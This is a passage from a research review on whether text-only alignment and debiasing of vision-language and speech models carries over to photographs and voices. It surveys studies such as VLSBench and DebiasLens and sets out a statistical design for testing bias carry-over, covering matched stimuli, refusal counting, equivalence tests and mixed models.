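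After this training, LLaVA-1.5's share of harmful answers to prompts that combined text and pictures fell from 76% to 8% on one set of prompts and from 38% to 2% on another. LLaVA-1.6's share fell from 55% to 2% on the first set and from 41% to 2% on the second. The training took about two hours, compared with about 14 for training on text and pictures together.

Chakraborty and colleagues also found that unlearning with text and pictures worked less well, and concluded that adding pictures had no benefit. However, the data with pictures covered fewer kinds of harm, which they acknowledge as a likely reason. The comparison therefore doesn't show that pictures are unnecessary when both kinds of data cover the same harms. (Xu and colleagues report that their method beat this unlearning, which they describe as text-based. But they used the version that Chakraborty and colleagues had trained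 on text and pictures, so they didn't compare their method with text-only training.)

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *VLSBench* that text training looks sufficient partly because of how researchers test it. They describe visual leakage, in which the wording of a test question reveals what is harmful in the picture, so a model can refuse correctly without using the picture.

To measure leakage, where a question's text gives away the harm in its picture, Hu and colleagues had a safety model judge the questions in four existing tests with and without their pictures. In one test, the model flagged 54.8% of the questions as harmful when it saw the picture, and 54.4% both with and without it. The difference was less than one percentage point in all four tests, so they largely tested how models respond to text.

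The researchers then built a new test, VLSBench, with 2,241 pairs of a picture and a question that sounds harmless on its own. For example, a question about getting fast results with "this equipment" becomes worrying only if the picture shows drugs and syringes. A response counts as safe if the model refuses or gives a warning. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning on safe responses, using either text alone or text with pictures:

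| Model | Training | Safe responses, older test with leakage | Safe responses, VLSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 50.6% | 6.6% |
| | Text only | 96.4% | 14.0% |
| | Text and pictures | 99.2% | 21.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 64.6% | 8.7% |
| | Text only | 97.8% | 14.7% |
| | Text and pictures | 99.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 87.2% | 13.8% |
| | Text only | 98.8% | 67.4% |
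| | Text and pictures | 100% | 78.4% |

On the older test, text-only training looks almost as good as training with pictures. On VLSBench, it is clearly worse but still better than no additional training. There, text-only training produced 31% as much improvement as training with pictures for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 50% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 83% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Leakage therefore exaggerates the benefit of text-only training but doesn't account for all of it.

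The reason text training helped is less clear. Every pair in VLSBench is unsafe, so a model that always gave a warning would score 100%. The trained models may have become better at noticing danger in pictures, or just more cautious in general. On 200 of the questions, the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B gave "safe" responses 16% of the time with the picture and 29.5% without it. There was no danger to notice without the picture, so many of the safe responses in that condition must have had another cause, such as the missing picture. Adding equivalent pairs with safe pictures would show how much of the improvement is general caution.

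Findings on the side effects of unlearning also conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered ordinary questions about pictures as accurately after unlearning as before. But when Hu and colleagues applied text-only unlearning to the same model, the model produced repetitive text and scored zero on two tests of general ability. Their text-only fine-tuning did not have these effects.

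### Making image search less biased using text

Refusal tests don't measure stereotypes, but some research on CLIP does. CLIP's two encoders place images and text in the same vector space, so researchers can train it on descriptions and then use it on photographs.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Vison-Language* [sic] *Models with Text-Only Training*, tested whether CLIP could learn to recognize blond hair equally well in men and women. They trained on 10,000 descriptions generated by a language model, with equal numbers for every combination of hair color and gender. They kept both encoders frozen and trained only a few vectors added to the labels that CLIP matches with each image. In one version of CLIP, this raised accuracy for the worst-recognized group from 72.8% to 85.3%, about the same as the best method trained on photographs.

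Ordinary text training was less successful because the model learned to match words in the labels with the same words in the descriptions. Its errors on photographs increased while its errors on text decreased. Requiring the model to predict gender as well as hair color made the task harder and reduced this problem.

Yang and colleagues used labeled photographs to decide when to stop training, so the study still depended on some images. A question about hair color also has a correct answer, unlike the question of whether "logical" or "emotional" better fits a job applicant.

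An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, measured something closer to a stereotype. They gave CLIP search phrases that mention no gender, such as "a photo of a CEO", and checked whether the top 1,000 photographs showed mostly men or mostly women. The score, called Max Skew, is zero if the results are balanced. If the collection contains equal numbers of men and women, and s is the larger gender's share of the results:

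skew = 100 × ln(s / 0.5)

A skew of 33.5 means that about 70% of the results show the same gender.

Their method, DebiasLens, splits an encoder's vectors into a larger number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It finds features that are active for nearly all examples of one gender but not the other and sets the strongest ones to zero. It then uses the modified features to rebuild the vector and mixes this with the original. For the text encoder, An and colleagues found the features using captions alone, so this version is a test of text-only debiasing on photographs. The table shows the skew for two kinds of search phrase:

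| Encoder changed | Smaller CLIP, occupations | Smaller CLIP, stereotypes | Larger CLIP, occupations | Larger CLIP, stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33.5 | 32.5 | 31.5 | 30.0 |
| Image | 21.5 | 18.3 | 20.4 | 11.2 |
| Text | 16.2 | 8.1 | 27.6 | 21.2 |
| Both | 19.4 | 10.3 | 25.1 | 24.2 |

Changing only the text encoder made the results more balanced in all four columns, but worked much better in the smaller model. In the larger one, changing the image encoder worked better. An and colleagues suggest this is because the larger model processes images at a higher resolution, but two models are too few to tell.

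The effects of the two changes also don't add together. An and colleagues tested four kinds of phrase on each model. In seven of the eight cases, changing both encoders gave a result between those of changing each one alone. In the eighth, changing both gave a worse result than changing either alone.

Some overlap is expected because CLIP multiplies the matching components of a text and an image when it calculates their similarity. If a search phrase has a gender component of 0.4 and a photograph has one of 0.5, gender contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to their similarity. Halving either component reduces this to 0.10. Halving the other as well removes only another 0.05, because the contribution is already smaller.

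But this calculation also implies that changing both encoders should work better than changing one. Since it usually didn't, DebiasLens must do more than shrink a gender component shared by the phrases and the photographs. One possibility is that the two changes interfere with each other, because DebiasLens finds features separately for each encoder.

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, found the expected pattern with a different method. They compared the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" to find directions that represent gender, then reduced those same directions in both encoders. On a collection of everyday photographs, the skew fell from 20.3 to 13.4 when they changed only the image vectors, 13.3 when they changed only the text vectors, and 11.8 when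 they changed both. Changing only the text vectors achieved over 80% of the full reduction.

Text-only methods don't always work this well. Lian and colleagues also tested two older methods that change only text vectors. These reduced the gender skew on the same collection from 20.3 to about 14. On another collection, where the groups combined gender and skin tone, the skew rose from 13.4 to 13.6 with one method and to 13.8 with the other.

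It is also uncertain whether these results apply to models that generate text. LLaVA, for example, uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, so changing the text encoder would not affect it. The equivalent would be training LLaVA's backbone on text, which none of the CLIP studies did. Changing the image encoder can reduce bias in this kind of model. When An and colleagues applied DebiasLens to InternVL2's image encoder, the share of questions with significantly different answers for men and women fell by 40% to 50%.

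### Refusing is one behavior and stereotyping is many

A refusal is easy to identify in a single answer because it usually starts with one of a few phrases. The same refusal also works for requests about weapons, drugs or fraud. Switching off about a hundred neurons can therefore make a model refuse many kinds of request less often.

Stereotyping usually shows only when we compare answers about different people, and it can affect many kinds of answer, such as suggested hobbies, salary estimates and stories. Reducing one bias may not affect others. When An and colleagues removed gender features from CLIP's image encoder, the age and race skews were nearly the same as when they removed random features.

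Alignment training doesn't necessarily weaken stereotypes. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL lost more of the female signal than its base version.

Results about refusals do matter for bias tests in which a model can decline to answer, because refusals can hide a preference. Suppose the employer's model says "logical" for 60% of men and 40% of women whenever it answers, and refuses 20% of the time with photographs. If we count refusals as neither word, the bias gap is:

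0.80 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.16

If more text training raised refusals with photographs to 60%, the gap would fall to 0.08. The employer would get fewer biased answers, but when the model did answer, it would still favor men for "logical" as strongly as before. A safeguard that works less well on pictures could also explain why *Edu-MMBias* found more bias with pictures.

A related mistake is to treat a model as unbiased because it doesn't mention a person's group. In *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations*, Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024) adapted a method that others had used to control refusals. They averaged LLaVA's internal vectors for 1,000 prompts with pictures that led it to mention race or appearance, subtracted the average for ordinary prompts, and removed the resulting direction from the model. On real photographs, mentions of race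 fell by 57% to 65%, depending on the counting method.

Mentioning race is a fairly specific behavior, which may be why removing one direction had such a large effect. But Ratzlaff and colleagues didn't test whether LLaVA still made different judgments about people of different races. They also used pictures to find the direction, so their result doesn't show what text training alone can do.

A direct test would train a backbone on text to stereotype less, then measure its bias gap with descriptions, photographs and voices. None of these studies did that, and none tested speech. In a system that transcribes speech first, text training should apply to a spoken request as it would to a typed one. A speech language model might have the same problem that Xu and colleagues found with pictures if its audio vectors differ too much from its text vectors. GPT-4o Audio's refusals to identify a speaker's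 gender suggest that safeguards can work with audio, but they don't show whether the model learned those safeguards from text.

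## How can a study test whether a bias carries over?

To test whether a bias carries over, a study has to change one thing at a time between the written cue and the image or voice. It also needs enough independent answers to tell a real change in the bias gap from chance. The procedure below compares written descriptions with photographs, using the employer's question of whether "logical" or "emotional" better describes an applicant.

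### Keep everything except the cue the same

A study should use the same model, version and settings in every condition. Hirota and colleagues compared a text-only model with a vision-language model, so the difference could have come from the models as easily as from the photographs.

The question also has to make sense in every condition. "Which word better describes this applicant, logical or emotional?" works after a description, a photograph or a recording, while a question about "the person in the picture" works only after the photograph. Half of the prompts should put "emotional" first, in case the model tends to choose whichever word comes first.

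The answer format can change the direction of a measured bias. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, tested GPT-5 on the same set of edited photographs with two answer formats. GPT-5 tended to pick the man when it had to choose which of two people looked more educated, but it gave women higher levels on average when it assigned an education level to one person at a time. A study that used one format for text and the other for images could therefore report a reversal caused by the format rather than the images.

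If a model's word probabilities are available, it is better to record the probability of "logical" than a single sampled answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this because it removes the random variation between repeated answers. Miller advises against removing that variation by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always give its most likely answer. Suppose a model would say "logical" with probability 0.55 for every man and 0.45 for every woman. At temperature zero it would say "logical" for every man and no woman, so a gap of 0.10 would become a gap of 1.

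### The conditions and what they isolate

The test needs seven conditions. This is what the model receives about a female applicant in each:

| Condition | Input |
|---|---|
| No cue | "an applicant" |
| Label | "a woman" |
| Photograph | Her photograph |
| Photograph with label | Her photograph and "a woman" |
| Caption | "A woman of about 40 with short hair and a gray jacket, smiling slightly" |
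| Drawn label | An image of the words "a woman" on a plain background |
| Label with neutral image | "a woman" and a picture of an empty office |

The first four conditions cross modality with whether the prompt states the person's gender, as Ambilduke and colleagues did with voices. The other three link the label to the photograph, so that a researcher can see at which step the gap changes:

| Comparison | What a difference in the gap comes from |
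|---|---|
| Label and photograph | Everything that changes when a picture replaces the words |
| Label and label with neutral image | Having an image at all |
| Label with neutral image and drawn label | Reading the words from pixels instead of as text |
| Label and caption | The other details in the photograph, such as age and clothing |
| Caption and photograph | Seeing those details instead of reading them, plus anything the caption leaves out |
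| Photograph and photograph with label | Having the gender stated |
| Label with neutral image and photograph with label | What the person's appearance adds when the gender is already known |

The input without a cue is identical for men and women, so any gap there is noise. Results from this input also show which group's rate the cue has changed. If the model outputs "logical" for 50% of applicants with no cue, 60% of men and 50% of women, the label "a man" has raised the rate and the label "a woman" has not changed it.

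Drawn labels are worth including because a model's answers can change when it reads words from an image, even if it reads them perfectly. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same test questions as typed text, as text rendered in an image, and as a mixture of the two. They first had each model transcribe the image and kept only the questions it copied without a mistake. GPT-5-mini, the most consistent model, gave the same answer in all three forms 90.7% of the time, and Phi-4 did so 14.9% of the time. These were knowledge and mathematics questions, so the study doesn't show whether a bias gap would change.

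A study should use several neutral images, because even a blank one has reversed some gaps between men and women. The captions for a matched man and woman should be identical apart from the gendered words. A person should write or check them, since a caption written by the tested model will contain only what that model detected in the image.

A study that uses recordings replaces the caption with a transcript and a description of the voice, and the neutral image with a silent clip. It replaces the drawn label with a spoken sentence, such as "The applicant is a woman". The same narrator reads the sentence for every applicant, so the narrator's voice can't account for the gap.

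Each group also needs more than one type of written cue, such as a label, a set of first names and a short biography. Tonneau and colleagues found that adding cues of the same type helps much less. Three lists of names with little overlap shifted the models' answers in almost the same pattern (a correlation of about 0.99), while names and dialect often shifted them differently. A name, like a photograph, is an implicit cue, so comparing the two avoids some of the problems of comparing a label with a photograph.

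### Matched pictures

Researchers can make matched pictures with an image generator. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used Midjourney to create a set called PAIRS. They asked for a scene, such as a person cooking dinner, then used the generator's "variation" command to produce similar pictures of a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They checked by hand that each group of four matched. PAIRS has 200 pictures of 50 scenes, many of them ambiguous, such as a person in scrubs who could be a doctor or a nurse.

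PAIRS would suit a test of carry-over because each picture began as a phrase like "a photo portrait of a Black woman cooking dinner", which could serve as the matching written cue. But the pictures also differ slightly in background. Fraser and Kiritchenko accepted this, arguing that a model whose bias grows because of such details has a problem anyway. That is reasonable for an audit, but in a test of carry-over the effect of an unintended detail could be mistaken for an effect of modality. The set is also small, and the gender test used 20 scenes, with 40 pictures of men and 40 of women.

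Editing real photographs gives closer matches. Chen and colleagues took 48 photographs of people at work and had an image editor change only the face, producing ten versions of each for five racial groups and two genders. The average change was about six times as large inside the face as outside it. Some faults remained:

- About 12% of the edited faces had a different expression from most other versions of the same photograph.
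- Some edits put a man's face on a woman's body, or the reverse. The gender gap in estimated salary was 14.8% for these pictures and 11.2% where face and body matched.
- The researchers checked the labels by having GPT-4o name each person's race and gender in a subset of the pictures. It was right about both 97.9% of the time, but this doesn't show how well the other models recognized them.

Standard face sets provide many more people. UTKFace has over 20,000 portraits labeled by age, race and sex, and CelebA has about 200,000 pictures of celebrities. In these collections, pose, lighting and expression vary, and a model may recognize the celebrities. The Chicago Face Database, which Kamruzzaman and Kim used, avoids most of these problems because everyone has a neutral expression. But the men and women in it are still different people who may differ in age or attractiveness, so a researcher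 has to match them on those features or include many of each.

Photographs collected from the web are the hardest to interpret. For *VISBIAS*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) searched Google Images for combinations of race, gender and occupation and kept 700 results. Chen and colleagues gave one Gemini model the same multiple-choice questions about these photographs and about their own edited ones. The distributions of answers for men and women were further from the overall distribution with the web photographs than with the edited ones. Uncontrolled backgrounds and clothing may explain this, but the two sets also cover partly different occupations.

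Running a test without its pictures shows whether the questions give away the answer, a problem that Hu and colleagues call visual leakage. Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran several existing tests this way in *Mapping Bias in Vision Language Models*. On VL-StereoSet, in which a model chooses a caption for a picture, the models picked the stereotyped caption 50% to 60% of the time without a picture, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding the picture lowered this by only about five percentage points for three of the models. Most of the bias the test measures therefore comes from the captions.

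### Matched voices

The most natural voice pairs come from real people who read the same text. Holtermann and colleagues made some of their pairs from recordings in the Speech Accent Archive, in which every speaker reads the same passage. They paired men and women whose ages were within five years of each other. Because the recordings all use one passage, the results might not hold for other topics.

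Synthetic voices can read any text, but each system offers a limited number of voices. The text also must not reveal the speaker's gender, which is harder to avoid in some languages than others. In Spanish, adjectives describing the speaker often change with the speaker's gender, so Liu and colleagues had to exclude these gendered forms from their passages.

Voice conversion is a compromise between the two. Software takes a recording and makes it sound like another person while keeping the words. *The Voice of Equity* (2026) used a system that encodes the words and the speaker's identity separately and then recombines them. Its purpose was to create training data for detecting cognitive impairment, but the same method could produce a male and a female version of one recording. Conversion can leave traces in the sound, as the pitch shifts did in the study by Holtermann and colleagues. A fair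 test therefore compares two converted recordings, one changed to a man's voice and one to a woman's, rather than an original and a conversion.

### Record recognition and refusals separately

After the main test, the researcher should start a new conversation with the same model and ask it to identify the gender of each person in the images or recordings. The conversation should be new because a question about gender could influence the answers that follow it. If the model declines to answer, the researcher can check indirectly, for example by seeing whether it writes "he" or "she" when it summarizes what the person said.

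Refusals should count as a third kind of answer, alongside "logical" and "emotional". Dropping them can hide a bias, as in this invented case:

| | "Logical" | "Emotional" | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 100 women | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Here the model would have called 60 of the women "emotional" but declined to answer for 30 of those 60. With refusals included, it calls 60% of men and 40% of women "logical", a gap of 0.20. Without them, the women's share is 40 out of 70, or 57%, and the gap falls to 0.03. Showing all three columns lets readers judge how the refusals affected the gap.

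Published studies often lose information about refusals. Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of their two-person comparisons, and 87% of those discarded were refusals. The share they kept was the same for men and women but differed somewhat by race, especially when they asked the model whom it would feel more comfortable approaching. Huang and colleagues classified refusals as unbiased. GPT-4o refused their multiple-choice questions but answered yes-or-no questions about the same photographs, so its apparent fairness depended on the question format.

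### A worked example

Suppose the employer's test produces 1,000 independent answers in each of four cells:

| | Men who get "logical" | Women who get "logical" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Photograph | 55% | 45% | 0.10 |

The gap is smaller by 0.10 with photographs. To see how much of this could be chance, we need the standard error, which measures how far the result would typically vary if we repeated the study. A proportion p based on n answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of the four cells add up:

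standard error = √[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 1,000] ≈ 0.031

95% interval = 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.031, or about 0.04 to 0.16

The interval excludes zero, so the bias is weaker with photographs. The gap with photographs has its own interval, about 0.06 to 0.14, which also excludes zero, so the bias has carried over in a weaker form. The log odds ratio supports the same conclusion, falling from 0.81 to 0.40.

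Misrecognition explains more of the reduction when the recognition rate is lower. At a recognition rate of 75%, the misrecognition formula accounts for the whole reduction. At 95%, it accounts for only 0.02 and leaves 0.08 unexplained (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.14), so something else must have weakened the bias.

Both interpretations depend on the recognition rate being exactly 75%. If that figure came from only 100 faces, the true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 83%, and the predicted gap could be from 0.07 to 0.13.

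The labeled photographs provide a check that doesn't rely on the formula. If misrecognition caused the reduction, stating the person's gender should bring the gap back to about 0.20. If the gap stays near 0.10, the cause is probably something else. The check is imperfect because naming a group can also make a model more cautious.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the employer had collected only 100 answers per cell and found the same percentages. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.09 to 0.29, so the difference would no longer be significant. This wouldn't show that the bias is the same in both modalities, because the data would fit a gap that had disappeared with photographs just as well as one that had stayed the same. A very small study is unlikely to find a significant difference even when a real one exists.

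An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gaps differ by enough to matter, and looks for evidence against it. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tests whether the true difference is within it. The usual method is two one-sided tests. With a margin of 0.05, one test must reject the possibility that the gap with photographs is smaller than the gap with text by 0.05 or more, and the other must reject the possibility that it is larger by 0.05 or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the gaps are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05.

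For example, if each cell had 4,000 answers and the gap were 0.20 in text and 0.19 with photographs, the 90% interval for the difference between the gaps would be about −0.02 to 0.04. The test would succeed, and the gap with photographs would have to be close to 0.20, so the bias would have carried over at nearly full strength. This works only if the margin is much smaller than the gap in text. If the text gap were 0.03, a gap of −0.01 with photographs would differ from it by less than the margin, even though the direction had reversed.

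Equivalence takes a lot of data to show. To have an 80% chance of success when the true gaps are identical, with proportions of 0.60 and 0.40 in both modalities, the number of independent answers needed in each cell is:

n = 4 × 0.24 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / 0.05² ≈ 3,300

The 0.24 is p(1 − p) for one cell, 1.645 comes from the 5% level of the two tests, and 1.28 comes from the 80% chance of success. Detecting that a gap has halved from 0.20 to 0.10, with the same chance of success, takes only about 770 answers per cell. With 1,000 answers per cell, the equivalence test would fail even if the two measured gaps were identical, because the 90% interval would extend 0.051 either way. Even with 3,300, a true difference of 0.02 between the gaps would lower the chance of success to about 54%.

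The researcher should choose the margin before seeing the results and justify it by what matters in practice. A margin of 0.05 allows the difference in treatment between men and women to change by at most five applicants in every hundred. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also uses a margin of five percentage points and repeats the test with three and seven. In the employer's test, a three-point margin would require about 9,100 answers per cell, and a seven-point margin about 1,700.

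Another option is to report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the worked example, this is 0.10 + 1.645 × 0.031, or about 0.15, so the study rules out only very large differences.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still be within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well models solve logic puzzles in English and Korean, with a margin of ten points. All 12 models that could be tested passed, although four showed significant differences of up to 4.8 points. In a large study of bias, reporting such a difference as a failure to carry over would be misleading.

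### Many answers about one face

All of these calculations assume independent answers, but repeated answers about one person are not independent. Features particular to that person's face, such as a stern expression that makes the model say "logical" more often, affect every answer.

The design effect measures how much information this costs. If there are m answers about each face, and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same face, then:

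design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers they are worth. There is no published value of ρ for this kind of test, but *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.27 between answers to the same prompt. With that value, 1,000 answers about women are worth:

| Faces | Answers per face | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
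|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 27.7 | 36 |
| 50 | 20 | 6.1 | 163 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.1 | 481 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

If the photographs in the worked example showed 50 men and 50 women, with 20 answers about each person, the 95% interval for the difference would widen from 0.04 to 0.16 to about −0.02 to 0.22, and the result would no longer be significant. Collecting more answers about the same people would hardly help, because 50 faces can never provide more information than about 185 independent answers (50/0.27). The equivalence test would need at least 890 faces of each gender to match 3,300 independent answers per gender. A pilot study should therefore estimate ρ before the researcher decides how many photographs to collect.

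On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that ignoring which questions shared a passage made the standard error about a third of what it should be.

A mixed model is a standard way to deal with grouped answers. It is a regression that estimates the effects of interest together with the variation between faces and between items, which here are word pairs such as "logical" and "emotional". For the employer's test it could be:

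log odds of the male-typed word = b₀ + b₁ × man + b₂ × photo + b₃ × man × photo + face + item

"Man" is 1 for men and 0 for women, and "photo" is 1 for photographs and 0 for labels. b₁ is the bias gap with labels, as a log odds ratio, and b₃ is how much that gap changes when photographs replace labels. Without the face and item terms, the worked example gives b₁ = 0.81 and b₃ = 0.40 − 0.81 = −0.41. The face term allows each person to get the male-typed word more or less often than others of the same gender. With fewer faces, the estimate of b₃ is less certain, however many answers the study collects about each face.

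The item term does the same for word pairs, but it only allows some pairs to produce more male-typed answers overall. Pairs can also differ in the size of their gender gap, or in how much that gap changes with photographs. The regression should let both vary by item, or the results may apply only to the pairs tested. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar warning about comparing models on groups of related questions, where a term for the group alone does little to improve the comparison.

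Mixed models don't make up for having very few faces in a study. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for methods that correct standard errors for grouping. With 11 to 20 groups, tests designed for a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

Edited photographs can reduce the number of faces needed. If the male and female versions come from the same original, comparing them within each pair cancels out whatever they share, such as the jacket or the background. A correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' scores halves the variance of their difference, according to the formula Miller gives for paired comparisons.

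### Testing whether alignment training reaches images

A study like *Edu-MMBias*, in which Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o only after its training, can't show whether alignment training reaches images. The direct test measures every condition before and after training on text alone, with the image encoder and connecting layer frozen. These are invented gaps for such a test:

| Condition | Before | After text-only training |
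|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| First name | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Drawn label | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Photograph | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The training reduced the gap by 0.20 with text labels but by only 0.04 with photographs. Modality doesn't explain this difference, because the training worked almost as well with drawn labels, which are images, and barely worked with first names, which are text. The model has learned to be careful when a person's gender is stated explicitly, whatever the modality. More training examples with names and other implicit cues might therefore help with photographs too.

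A second copy of the model should receive the same amount of training on unrelated text, since any further training can change a model's answers. The researcher should also measure recognition and refusals again, because a change in either can shrink the gap without changing the model's associations.

This test needs more data than the earlier one because it compares two changes. With 1,000 independent answers per cell, the 0.16 difference between the change for labels and the change for photographs would have a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.25.

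### From results to conclusions

A study may find several of the patterns below at once. "Clear" means that the 95% interval excludes zero.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Clear gaps in the same direction with labels and photographs, and a difference within the margin | The bias carries over at about the same strength |
| A clear but smaller gap with photographs, as the recognition rate predicts, which recovers when the prompt states the gender | The bias carries over, and misrecognition hides part of it |
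| A smaller gap with photographs than the recognition rate predicts | Photographs trigger the bias less, or the model recognizes gender without using it |
| A larger gap with photographs, and an equally large one with captions | Details such as age or clothing add to the gap, whether the model sees them or reads about them |
| A larger gap with photographs than with captions | Seeing the person adds to the bias, unless the captions leave out something important |
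| A different gap when a neutral image accompanies the label | Having an image changes the answers, so the label with a neutral image is the better baseline for photographs |
| Different gaps for drawn labels and for typed labels with a neutral image | Reading the words from pixels changes their effect |
| A clear gap with labels, and one within a small margin of zero with photographs, despite good recognition | The bias does not carry over to these photographs |
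| A clear gap in the opposite direction with photographs | The bias reverses, though unmatched details in the photographs could be the reason |
| No clear gap with labels, but a clear one with photographs | There is a bias that the text test misses |
| Different refusal rates with labels and photographs | The modality affects whether the model answers, so the gap alone is not enough to compare them |
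| A difference that is neither clear nor within the margin | The study is inconclusive and needs more independent faces or items |
| After text-only training, smaller gaps with typed and drawn labels but not with names or photographs | The training works for explicit cues and not for implicit ones |
| After text-only training, smaller gaps in every condition, with recognition and refusals unchanged | The training on text reaches images |
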